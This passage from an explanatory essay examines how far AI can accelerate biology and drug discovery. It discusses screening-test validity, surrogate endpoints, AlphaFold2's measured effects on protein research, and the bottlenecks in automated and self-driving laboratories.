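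The number of compounds tested determines how strict the first threshold can be. A company that tests 1,000 compounds for each one it takes forward can accept only the top 0.1%, and one that tests 100,000 can accept only the top 0.001%. The next table shows the share of chosen compounds that succeed in the model if 1 compound in 100 would work in patients.

| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 tested per compound chosen | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
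|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

When the correlation is 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises the success rate from 14 to 21 percent. Raising the correlation to 0.5 instead improves the success rate slightly more, with no extra compounds. When the correlation is only 0.1, testing 100 times as many compounds barely helps, and raising the correlation to 0.2 helps more. Scannell and Bosley found that raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many compounds across much of the range they studied. They suggest that a fall in this correlation, known as predictive validity, could explain why drug research became less productive while its tools improved greatly.

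Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their calculations, 1 candidate in 10 is good enough. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good one for every 14 candidates screened. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, finding a good one takes 70 candidates, and the selection is still less accurate. A second test can make the selection worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but poorly with results in patients. If a drug has already worked in one kind of mouse, success in a very similar mouse adds little evidence that it will work in people.

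The model simplifies a lot. It reduces years of laboratory work to a single score, assumes that the starting collection of compounds stays equally good, and applies to early research, where successes are rare. It also uses bell curves, though Scannell and Bosley mostly got similar results with other distributions. A bigger weakness is that the comparison leaves out the cost of each improvement. Companies know how to test ten times as many compounds, but nobody has a reliable way to raise a correlation from 0.4 to 0.5.

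Researchers often can't tell whether they have raised the correlation between a laboratory test's results and patients' results. To measure a correlation of about 0.5 to within 0.1, they would need results for more than 200 compounds in both the test and patients. There are only about 1,000 approved drugs for all diseases combined. Companies rarely give patients compounds that failed in mice, so they don't find out how many of those would have worked.

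Scannell and Bosley advise experienced scientists to trust their own judgment about which tests are valid, even if it means testing a tenth as many compounds. But as Malina notes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that people develop reliable intuitions when feedback is quick and clear, but not when it is slow and noisy. A drug researcher may see only a handful of final results in a career. AI could draw on everyone's results at once, but it would still have few for any one disease.

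AI can move a company across the table by designing or screening more compounds, or down it by predicting what happens in patients. Better prediction is worth more, but it is harder to achieve because the evidence for it comes from patients.

### Outcomes that take decades

Even a trial in people can take too long if the result that matters is years away. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug reduces deaths by 20 percent. By a standard formula, they need to observe about 630 deaths. Americans in their early fifties die at a rate of about 0.5 percent a year, so a trial with 10,000 of them would take more than a decade. It would take about a year and a half with 100,000 of them, or with 10,000 people aged about 80, who die at roughly ten times the rate.

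Those shortcuts work only if the drug starts saving lives soon after people take it. If a treatment given at 50 prevents dementia at 75, a trial would need to run for about 25 years to detect the benefit, even with a million volunteers.

Researchers therefore look for an early marker that can stand in for the final outcome, which doctors call a surrogate endpoint. Some are excellent, such as the amount of virus in an HIV patient's blood. A drug that lowers it will usually keep patients alive longer, and a blood test shows the change within weeks. A good marker can shorten a ten-year trial to a few months, so finding more of them is among the most valuable things AI could do for medicine.

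But a treatment can improve a marker and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Researchers tested this practice in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, against 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs improved the marker but more than doubled the death rate. Irregular beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could set off more dangerous rhythms.

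A marker that works for one drug can also fail for another. Statins, the most common cholesterol drugs, prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL, or "bad", cholesterol. Pfizer's torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25 percent and raised HDL, or "good", cholesterol by about 72 percent. Yet in a trial with about 15,000 patients, 93 people taking it died, against 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol tests do not measure.

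Scannell and Bosley borrow the term "domain of validity" from physics, where it means the range of conditions in which a theory holds. Newton's mechanics, for example, predicts the orbits of moons but not the behaviour of electrons. A marker has a domain of validity too, and researchers learn its limits by waiting for the final outcome at least once. This is a problem for AI because the more a new treatment differs from older ones, the less researchers can tell from old trials whether the marker still works.

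Waymo's injury record similarly stands in for its record on deaths. It is probably a good proxy, since many of the mistakes that injure people can also kill them. It would be misleading if driverless cars had a fault that rarely hurt anyone but was usually fatal when it did.

### Systems that nobody can predict far ahead

Chaos also limits forecasts, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow until they swamp the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the laws exactly. If an error in measuring the weather doubled every two days, measuring everything 1,000 times more precisely would add only ten doublings, or 20 days of useful forecasts. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, where very small errors grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. More intelligence can bring forecasts closer to that limit, but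 it can't make up for the lack of measurements too precise for anyone to take.

Even when chaos makes details unpredictable, averages are often predictable, and many useful questions are about averages. Nobody can forecast rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will be warmer than January. The body also corrects many disturbances, for instance by holding its temperature steady, so chaos is probably a smaller obstacle in medicine than noise or misleading tests.

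People can also control a system that they can't predict far ahead, as long as they keep measuring it. This is the main argument of Feala, who wants biologists to rely less on explaining the body and more on adjusting treatments as results come in. A person with diabetes does not need to know next month's blood sugar to choose today's dose of insulin. But this kind of control needs frequent measurements. If errors double every two days, an error grows by about 40 percent between daily checks and more than 30,000-fold between monthly ones.

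## Whether predictions can replace laboratory experiments

Accurate enough predictions would avoid most of these limits, because nobody would have to run the experiments. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of Google DeepMind's protein program, which predicts structures that a laboratory may take years to determine. If AI predictions can replace experiments anywhere in biology, they should have done so for protein structures.

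### What AlphaFold2 predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, they make and purify the protein, grow it into a crystal, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the shape from the pattern of scattered rays. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that one structure costs about $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Most attempts fail. A large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 obtained structures for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it chose, according to Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for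 Knowledge*.

AlphaFold2 gets much of its information by comparing related proteins from many species. These proteins have slightly different amino acid sequences but nearly the same shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a matching change in the other as the protein evolves, so the program can infer which parts of the chain lie close together. It learned to turn such clues into shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already solved.

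Every two years, the organisers of a contest ask teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. They score predictions out of 100 and treat 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020.

In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted protein structures online for free, and a year later it added nearly every other known protein, bringing the total to more than 200 million. Laboratories had determined the structures of about 130,000 different proteins since the 1970s. For economists, the release is a good natural experiment (an event that lets researchers measure an effect without running a trial). The prediction tool does one clearly defined task, few people expected it to work so well, and everyone got it at once. Biologists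 also learned much more from it about some proteins than others, because laboratories had already solved some of them.

### What happened to the experiments

Hill and Stein first counted the structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. If predictions had replaced experiments, the number should have fallen after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. It stayed about the same or rose slightly. More than 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. They also did not move much towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score that AlphaFold2 gives the proteins they solved fell by only about one point on a 100-point scale.

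One possible reason researchers still solve structures experimentally is that they have spent their careers learning to do it and want to continue. Hill and Stein take this seriously, but point out that the leading journals still publish the results as often as before.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaFold2's predictions with experimental data for 102 crystal structures. It estimated that about 10 percent of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. The predictions also ignored the protein's surroundings and any molecules attached to it, but a drug developer often needs to know the protein's shape with a particular drug attached. This gap is narrowing because AlphaFold3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together with other molecules. Some proteins switch between two stable shapes,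 and AlphaFold2 normally predicts only one of them, according to *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025).

AlphaFold2 has also made experiments easier. An X-ray pattern records how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up, and biologists need both to calculate a protein's shape. They usually fill the gap by starting from the shape of a similar protein. Before 2021, a laboratory had to have already solved that shape, but now they can use a predicted one. Among X-ray structures of proteins unlike any solved before, the share that biologists solved by starting from a similar protein's shape rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. Yet the total number of structures hardly changed, which suggests that interpreting the pattern was not the main bottleneck, since a team still has to make the protein and grow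 the crystal.

### Research on newly covered proteins

Most biologists who use protein structures don't determine them experimentally. To measure AlphaFold2's effect on this wider group, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8 percent already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold2's predictions came out. These proteins are the comparison group, because the predictions added little for them. The other 92 percent had no experimental structure and gained a predicted one.

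Proteins that already had a structure started with about nine times as many papers each as those without one, because biologists had worked out the structures of the important proteins first. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers, and left out papers that report structures. Before 2021, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the newly covered proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

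The biologist Andrea Pauli and colleagues, who study fertilisation in zebrafish, knew that eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of a sperm protein, Tmem81, that nobody had linked to reproduction, so the group didn't have to solve that structure themselves. But the prediction also led them to suspect that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and they ran further laboratory experiments to check.

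The size of the increase is less certain than it looks, because the 16 percent figure comes from comparing two falls. After 2021, the number of recorded papers fell by about 39 percent for proteins that already had a structure and by about 29 percent for the rest, probably because the database's curators take time to add papers. If they added papers on newly covered proteins faster than papers on the others, the estimate is too high.

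Papers also cite AlphaFold2 surprisingly rarely. If it increased research on newly covered proteins by 35 percent, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on those proteins would not exist without it. But only about 2 percent of all protein papers that year cited its main publications, and papers on newly covered proteins cited them only about 50 percent more often than the rest. Many biologists probably look up a predicted structure without citing AlphaFold2, but some of the increase may have another cause.

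### Early drug research

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug researchers begin by testing which molecules attach to their target. Hill and Stein found no clear rise in these binding tests on newly covered proteins. Their best estimate is an increase of 2 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent. Early drug research could therefore have grown as much as basic research did without showing up clearly. The data also omit most tests run by companies, which rarely publish them.

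If there really was no rise, it seems unlikely that this was because laboratories had already solved all the proteins that matter for medicine. A US National Institutes of Health programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of these.

Hill and Stein think it more likely that a structure is of little use until biologists know what the protein does in a disease. Once they know, a structure can help chemists design a drug, as it did with the HIV drug saquinavir. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers found that the virus can't reproduce without a certain enzyme. Laboratories published the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit into it, and the FDA approved saquinavir in 1995. Even this unusually fast project took six years from the structure to the drug. For most newly covered proteins, biologists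 still have to find out what the protein does in a disease.

Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that "there is no single task that you could fully automate" with a meaningful effect on the rate of drug discovery. This claim goes further than the evidence. AlphaFold2 automated a task that was seldom the main obstacle, but a program that could predict which drugs work in patients would save companies from most of their failures.

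### More detail on familiar proteins

Mohnen and Gans instead measured what share of each protein AlphaFold2 predicts with reasonable confidence, using the confidence score it gives each amino acid. They then tested whether laboratories deposited more structures of well-covered proteins than of poorly covered ones after the release. Their data cover 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. They adjusted for protein length, earlier research, links to disease and other features that might have affected the trend anyway.

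They estimate that full coverage raised the number of deposited structures by 41 percent compared with no coverage. For proteins that laboratories had solved before, follow-up structures rose by 64 percent. Coverage averages 87 percent, so few proteins have none. The differences between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins are smaller, at 14 percent for deposited structures and 21 percent for follow-up structures.

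The number of proteins whose structures laboratories solved for the first time fell by an estimated 31 percent, but part of the fall seems to have begun before AlphaFold2. The kinds of structure that laboratories produced also changed.

| Kind of structure | Estimated effect of full coverage |
|---|---|
| A new shape of a particular protein | +41% |
| A protein with a biologically relevant molecule attached | +22% |
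| The first structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| A fold unlike any in the archive | −62% |

These results fit the idea that a prediction replaces some experiments and helps with others. A biologist who only wants a protein's basic shape can use the prediction instead of an experiment. One who wants to see how the protein moves or holds a drug can use the prediction to plan the experiment. Companies' follow-up structures rose by an estimated 248 percent, from a very low level, compared with 72 percent for universities. Drug developers may therefore be using AlphaFold2 mostly on proteins they already knew, and Hill and Stein's comparison would not capture that use.

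Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on later AI models, which will be trained on the results of today's experiments. The extra structures will help those models learn how proteins move and bind other molecules, which AlphaFold2 handles poorly. But if laboratories solve the structures of fewer unusual proteins, the models will have less to learn from in the areas where biologists know least. No laboratory has much reason to prevent this, because it would pay for the difficult experiment while everyone who trains a model would benefit. Mohnen and Gans suggest that public funders or AI companies could pay extra for structures of unusual proteins.

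This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Only about 1.5 percent of deposits are new folds, so the 62 percent fall could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 80 percent. The fall is also relative, measured by comparing well-covered proteins with poorly covered ones. The total need not have fallen if biologists now look for new folds mainly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, and later models would then get data where they need it most. No one has shown that a later model performed worse because of the change.

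### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies give more reason for optimism about research on unfamiliar proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold2 deposit 45 to 49 percent more structures than comparable structural biologists, and more unusual ones. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, measured the share of proteins chosen by laboratories that were unlike any in the archive. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold2 came out. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied.

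| Study | What it compares | Number of experimental structures | Exploration of new proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | The whole field before and after the release | About the same | More papers on proteins without a structure |
| Mohnen and Gans | Well-covered and poorly covered proteins | 41% more | No more first structures, fewer new folds |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who build on AlphaFold2 and others | 45 to 49% more | More unusual structures |
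| Sun and colleagues | The field and its own earlier trend | Not the focus | A long decline stopped |

The findings on total activity can be reconciled. Suppose laboratories solve 100 structures a year, half for well-covered proteins and half for poorly covered ones. If they switch to 58 and 42, they solve about 38 percent more structures for well-covered proteins than for poorly covered ones, but the total is still 100. So Mohnen and Gans could find a large rise while Hill and Stein found none. Mohnen and Gans's data also run to 2025, and their estimated effect grew each year, whereas Hill and Stein's count stops in early 2024.

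The Innovation Growth Lab figure has a different weakness, which is that productive, well-funded researchers may be quicker to take up a new tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar records to reduce this problem, but they accept that they can't establish cause and effect. They also count any researcher who cites work connected to AlphaFold2 as building on it, which overstates how many use it regularly.

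Qian's working paper *AI in the Lab* (2026) comes closest to showing that predictions replace experiments. By Hill and Stein's account, Qian found that within narrow classes of protein, biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence above 90. Mohnen and Gans think the two results are compatible, because an experiment adds little to a nearly perfect prediction, while a good but incomplete prediction is a useful starting point for experiments.

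The studies disagree more seriously about exploration. Sun and colleagues found that the decline stopped mainly among proteins with confident predictions, but Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures for those proteins. The choice of proteins may explain some of the disagreement. Mohnen and Gans studied only proteins that were in a curated database before 2017, while Sun and colleagues used nearly the whole archive, including proteins discovered later. The estimate of a 4.4-point gain also depends on the assumption that the old decline would have continued in a straight line.

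Sun and colleagues offer a simple rule that a prediction tool should widen research when it raises the chance of success by a larger ratio for unfamiliar subjects than for familiar ones. If a tool raises the chance from 50 to 60 percent for familiar proteins and from 5 to 15 percent for unfamiliar ones, the ratios are 1.2 and 3, so unfamiliar proteins become relatively more attractive to study. If it instead raised the chance for unfamiliar proteins to only 5.5 percent, a ratio of 1.1, researchers would have more reason to stay with familiar proteins. The rule leaves out how much each success is worth, but it explains why two AI tools could have opposite effects.

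### Predicting what cells will do

Proteins suited AI unusually well because there was a clear answer to learn and a huge evolutionary record to learn it from. Predicting how a whole cell responds to a change is much harder. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs. Nobody could test every pair in every type of cell, so a reliable "virtual cell", a model that predicts a cell's response to any change, would be very valuable.

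Ars Technica's *Some AI tools don't understand biology yet* (2025) reported on a test in which the biologists Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders used seven AI models to predict how active a cell's genes would become after somebody changed one or two of them. For pairs, they compared the models with a method that adds the effects of the two single changes. If switching on gene A raises the activity of gene C by two units, and switching on gene B raises it by one, the method predicts a rise of three. None of the AI models did better than this method, even though it can't predict unexpected interactions between A and B, which is the main reason to use a more complicated model.

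The poor result is probably due in large part to the data. Measuring all of a cell's gene activity normally destroys the cell, so biologists can't observe the same cell before and after a change. The response also depends on the type of cell, the size of the change and the time between the change and the measurement. Data from skin cells after one day may be little help in predicting how nerve cells respond after a week. There is also no evolutionary record of what happens when someone switches off a given pair of genes in a human liver cell.

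The test does not show that virtual cells are impossible. Most genes barely react to most changes, so a method that predicts almost no reaction can get a good average score while missing the few genes that matter. The models might rank differently under a different scoring method. Developers are also collecting far more data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model called State on experiments with more than 100 million cells and reported in June 2025 that the model predicted better than earlier methods. State was not among the seven models in the test. But even if its approach works, it depends on a very large number of experiments.

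### Designing new proteins

AI can also design proteins that do not exist in nature. Watson and colleagues introduced one well-established program, RFdiffusion, in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023). RFdiffusion starts from a random arrangement of amino acids and refines it step by step into a shape that should fit the target. Other programs then choose an amino acid sequence for that shape and help decide which candidates a laboratory should test.

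A search can be quick even if most designs fail. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of binding its target, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. At ten cents per letter, the DNA for 20 small proteins of 100 amino acids each would cost about $600. Some targets can be much harder than the average success rate suggests. Still, a laboratory can find out within weeks whether any of the designs bind, so a model would be useful even if eight out of nine of its designs failed.

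A protein that binds its target may still fail as a medicine. It may attach without changing what the target does, or it may also attach to other proteins and cause side effects. Even if it blocks the target, the disease may continue through another pathway. The protein also has to reach the right tissue before the body breaks it down, and reaching a target inside a cell is difficult. The patient's immune system may attack the protein. In Hill and Stein's outline of drug development, binding tests come in the second of four stages, after biologists have shown that the target matters and before animal studies and clinical trials.

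Protein-design models therefore speed up a stage that was already relatively fast. Binding tests can't reveal most of these problems, so they are also of limited use for predicting what will happen in patients.

### When a prediction is good enough

A prediction can replace an experiment when mistakes are cheap compared with checking. Let q be the chance that the prediction is wrong in a way that matters, L the loss from acting on a wrong prediction, and C the cost of the experiment. If the experiment would always give the right answer, it pays to skip it when

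q × L < C

Suppose solving a protein structure by experiment costs $100,000 and the predicted structure has a 10 percent chance of being seriously wrong. A laboratory planning a $20,000 follow-up study would lose $2,000 on average by relying on the prediction, so it should skip the experiment. A company about to spend $5 million designing a drug around the structure would lose $500,000 on average, so it should pay for the experiment. The two choices break even when an error would waste $1 million. This explains why companies still solve structures by experiment even though biologists rely on AlphaFold2 every day.

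Predictions of how cells respond have a larger q, and many of the experiments that would check them cost much less than determining a protein structure, so biologists will usually run the experiment. Drug trials are very expensive, but approving a bad drug can kill people. A model would need an excellent record across many different drugs before a regulator could let it replace a trial, and only trials can provide that record.

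Even where predictions replace some experiments, laboratories may run more experiments in total. If good predictions halve the number of experiments in each project but make three times as many projects worth starting, the total rises by half. Each project might still finish sooner, but only if laboratories can keep up with the extra work.

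## How much faster biology laboratories can run

Better predictions may give laboratories more work, so it matters how quickly they can do it. Enzyme engineering is a good example to examine because it uses most of the standard methods of molecular biology and researchers have automated it further than most laboratory work.

Phytase is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It helps animals get phosphate from their feed, but most versions work best in acid and much less well at neutral pH. To improve it, researchers make variants with a few changed amino acids, measure how well each one works and use the results to choose the next batch.

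### Where the time goes

The table follows one batch of variants through a laboratory where people do the work by hand. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | Working days | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the variants and design their DNA | 1 | Human labour |
| Order the DNA | 7 | Waiting for a supplier |
| Insert the DNA into bacteria and grow colonies | 1 | Biological growth |
| Pick colonies and grow more of each | 1 | Biological growth |
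| Extract the DNA and send it away for checking | 1 | Waiting for a supplier |
| Move the DNA to a strain that makes the protein, and grow it | 3 | Biological growth |
| Break open the cells and purify the protein | 1 | Human labour |
| Measure how well the protein works | 1 | Machine time |
| Analyse the results | 1 | Human labour |

The total is 17 working days, or about three and a half weeks. Suppliers account for eight of those days, growth for five, human labour for three and machine time for one. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) puts one round of protein tests at three to six weeks.

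If AI designed the variants and analysed the results instantly, the round would still take 15 days. Robots that purified and measured the proteins overnight could save almost two more days. The remaining 13 days are spent on deliveries and growth, which laboratories can shorten only by changing their methods.

Laboratories can cut some of the time they spend waiting for cells to grow. A bacterium has to double about 23 times to form a colony of ten million cells. *E. coli*, the usual laboratory species, doubles every 20 minutes in good conditions, so this takes just under eight hours. McCarty suggests switching to faster species such as *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes and could form the same colony in under four hours. But if a biologist leaves either species to grow overnight, the colonies will be ready by morning, so the faster one saves time only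 if a robot can start the next step during the night. Robots can't speed up the growth of human cells, which double about once a day and would need more than three weeks to multiply as much.

### One round a week

Singh, Lane and colleagues at the University of Illinois got rid of most of the waiting. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* describes how they improved two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks, testing fewer than 500 variants of each. Their best phytase was 26 times as active as the original at nearly neutral pH, and their best version of the other enzyme was 16 times as active.

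The team built each new variant by altering DNA they already had, so they rarely had to order more. They stopped checking the DNA sequence of every variant during the project, because spot checks found the intended change about 95 percent of the time. About one variant in 20 was therefore probably wrong, but that does little harm in a search where researchers examine the best variants again later. Robots tested the unpurified contents of the cells, and the team purified only some of the best variants. Without the suppliers, design and analysis, the steps in the table take seven days, which is about the pace the team achieved.

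AI also helped by choosing better variants. Of the 90 variants that the model ranked highest, 74 clearly beat the best single change. Only 4 of 36 did so when made by the obvious next step after the second round, which was to add a third change to the best pair. Better choices can save whole rounds, which matters more than saving a few hours on analysis.

### Testing many things at once

If a laboratory can't shorten a slow step, it can run more tests at once. In a pooled assay, researchers mix many candidates in one tube and use DNA sequencing to tell them apart. Cutts and colleagues tested aptamers this way. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a particular protein. The researchers added about 1,000 designs at a time to tiny beads coated with the protein, washed away whatever did not stick, and sequenced the rest. A strand whose share of the mixture rose had probably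 stuck to the beads. Each design cost about $3 to test.

Researchers can attach DNA tags to other molecules and count them in the same way. Methods like this can make tens of thousands or even millions of measurements in one experiment. *Wet-lab innovations will lead the AI revolution in biology*, a post on the blog Owlposting, predicts that such methods will matter more than better AI models, because developers have already trained models on most of the large public datasets. Its author works for a company that relies on such a method, but the argument fits the history of AlphaFold, which needed decades of other people's measurements.

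Miniaturisation also increases the number of tests. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a system that puts each reaction in its own droplet and can run about 100 million in ten hours. It works only if a good enzyme produces a signal, usually light, that a machine can read very quickly, and relying on that signal can mislead the search. In 2006 researchers sorted more than a million variants of one enzyme in under two hours and found one that was up to 367 times as efficient. But most of the improvement depended on the fluorescent label they had attached to make the reaction visible.

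Sorting took two hours in that project, but people first had to build the collection of variants by hand. Larger batches shorten a project only if they let researchers skip a round.

### Replacing the slow step

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing a new batch of cells for each one. Researchers break open bacteria in advance and keep the machinery that makes proteins. When they add DNA and an energy source, the mixture makes the protein. Robots at the University of Gothenburg go from DNA to purified protein in less than four hours, running up to 96 reactions at once, according to *Fully automated small scale cell free protein synthesis*. In the table above, making and purifying the protein takes four days.

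Claims about faster methods often refer to labour instead of elapsed time. Labcompare's *Protein-building Method is 50x Faster, Cheaper* describes MIDAS, a way to put new DNA into mammalian cells without first growing it in bacteria. Testing 384 variants took about four hours of hands-on work and $2,000 of reagents, compared with 192 hours and $20,000 for 24 variants by existing methods. Hands-on time per variant fell from eight hours to less than 40 seconds. The wait for results must have fallen by much less, because the cells still need time to make the protein. A method from the University of Washington lets one person make up to 192 purified proteins in under a week, according to UW CoMotion, the university's technology-transfer office. That is a large gain in output per person, but that person may still wait up to a week for the proteins.

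Continuous directed evolution removes the breaks between rounds. Researchers make a virus that infects bacteria multiply only if it carries a working version of the protein they want to improve. The virus mutates as it spreads, and better versions of the protein produce more copies of the virus. With a steady supply of fresh bacteria, the population can go through dozens of generations in a day without anyone building or picking variants. PRANCE, a robotic version, runs many of these populations side by side. Malina reports that scientists have used it to develop smaller gene editors, but notes that directed evolution needs a goal that an experiment can measure. Researchers can't easily make a virus's survival depend on whether a drug is safe for the liver, for example.

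### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. In the largest recent test in biology, OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis using Ginkgo Bioworks's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed the experiments for 480 plastic plates, each with room to test 78 mixtures four times. The best mixture made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

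The robots made each round much larger than a human team could have managed, but the six rounds took six months. Each reaction took about 20 hours, so the reactions accounted for only five days of that time. Even the last three rounds took nearly three weeks each. The reactions were short enough for weekly rounds, which would have given GPT-5 about 26 chances to learn from its results with the same 480 plates. Nobody knows whether that would have worked better.

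It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when the researchers gave the model web access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, having also just improved the cell extract and the DNA. Before it saw that paper, though, GPT-5 had suggested several of the cheap ingredients behind the earlier record. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, it produced detectable amounts of nine.

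In October 2026, Cutts and colleagues at Google Research reported a faster loop in their aptamer work, with three main rounds of about ten days each. In the first, none of 167 new designs stuck to thrombin, a blood-clotting protein. AI agents worked out that the fixed ends of each strand, which the laboratory needs for copying and sequencing, were interfering with the designed part. After they changed the designs, 26 percent stuck in the second round and 42 percent in the third. For myoglobin, a harder target, the share fell from 10 to 4 percent before rising to 34 percent.

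The speed came mainly from the choice of molecule, not from robots, since people did all the bench work. An aptamer is a piece of DNA, so researchers can order it and test it without cells. Each round took three bench steps instead of the seven that a protein needs. The results also gave little support to the idea of replacing experiments with predictions. Of 12 scores from existing computer models, 10 were at best barely better than chance at picking out the strands that stuck to myoglobin. The other two measured only how well a strand folds.

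The strongest binders were modified versions of known aptamers, and the entirely new ones that the team tested individually were much weaker. The team also had no comparison group in which agents designed new strands without seeing the earlier results, so it could not separate the benefit of the agents' reasoning from the benefit of trying again.

| Project | Rounds | Tests | Gain | Human help | Was the loop faster? |
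|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 4 in 4 weeks | Under 500 variants per enzyme | 16 and 26 times the activity | Little within each automated stage | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | 6 in 6 months | About 30,000 mixtures | 40% lower cost | Writing robot programs, preparing and loading materials, improving ingredients | Not clearly; the rounds were much larger |
| Cutts and colleagues | 3 main rounds of about 10 days | About 1,000 designs per round | Success rate up from 0 to 42% and from 10 to 34% | All bench work | Yes, because aptamers need no cells |

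Two newer projects add less evidence about speed. In November 2026, Hou, Yang and colleagues used an AI system to choose enzyme variants and a cloud laboratory to test them (*EnzymeRSI*). For an enzyme that produces light, 10 of 32 new variants were at least twice as active as the original after a single round. The researchers state that this was not an autonomous, multi-round campaign. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system connected to an automated laboratory proposes and tests ideas about how yeast works, so it has more freedom than a system searching for a better recipe. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the Chalmers researchers still expect people to set priorities and interpret the findings.

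These projects are probably better than average, because researchers publish successes more often than failures. They also have narrow goals. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* describes engineering whole cells, rather than single enzymes, as the next step.

### What automation costs and what still needs hands

A small robot for moving liquids costs roughly $10,000, a large one can cost several hundred thousand, and a full set of connected instruments can cost millions. If a laboratory's equipment costs $5 million and lasts ten years, it adds about $10,000 to the cost of each project when the laboratory runs one a week, and more than $80,000 when it runs one every two months. The main economic argument for cloud laboratories is that sharing equipment among many customers spreads its cost over more projects. But sharing can also bring back queues, and at Ginkgo, reactions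 sometimes ran longer than the planned 20 hours because the laboratory was busy.

Smith and colleagues report that once a laboratory has its equipment, materials cost more than staff. Running ten times as many experiments therefore takes much more money for chemicals and plastic plates, unless the experiments also become smaller or cheaper.

People still do a lot of work around the robots. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot programs and prepared and loaded the materials. AI is starting to take over the programming. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, report that 88 percent of their system's programs for a common type of laboratory robot passed their tests, compared with 32 percent for the robot maker's own AI tool. Even at that rate, if a project needed seven programs and each passed or failed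 independently, all seven would pass only about 41 percent of the time.

A wrong command to a robot can damage equipment or waste scarce materials (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Robots also jam, spill and run out of supplies. At an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, a graduate student gets an alert at night and tries to fix the problem from bed (Sisson, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, 2026).

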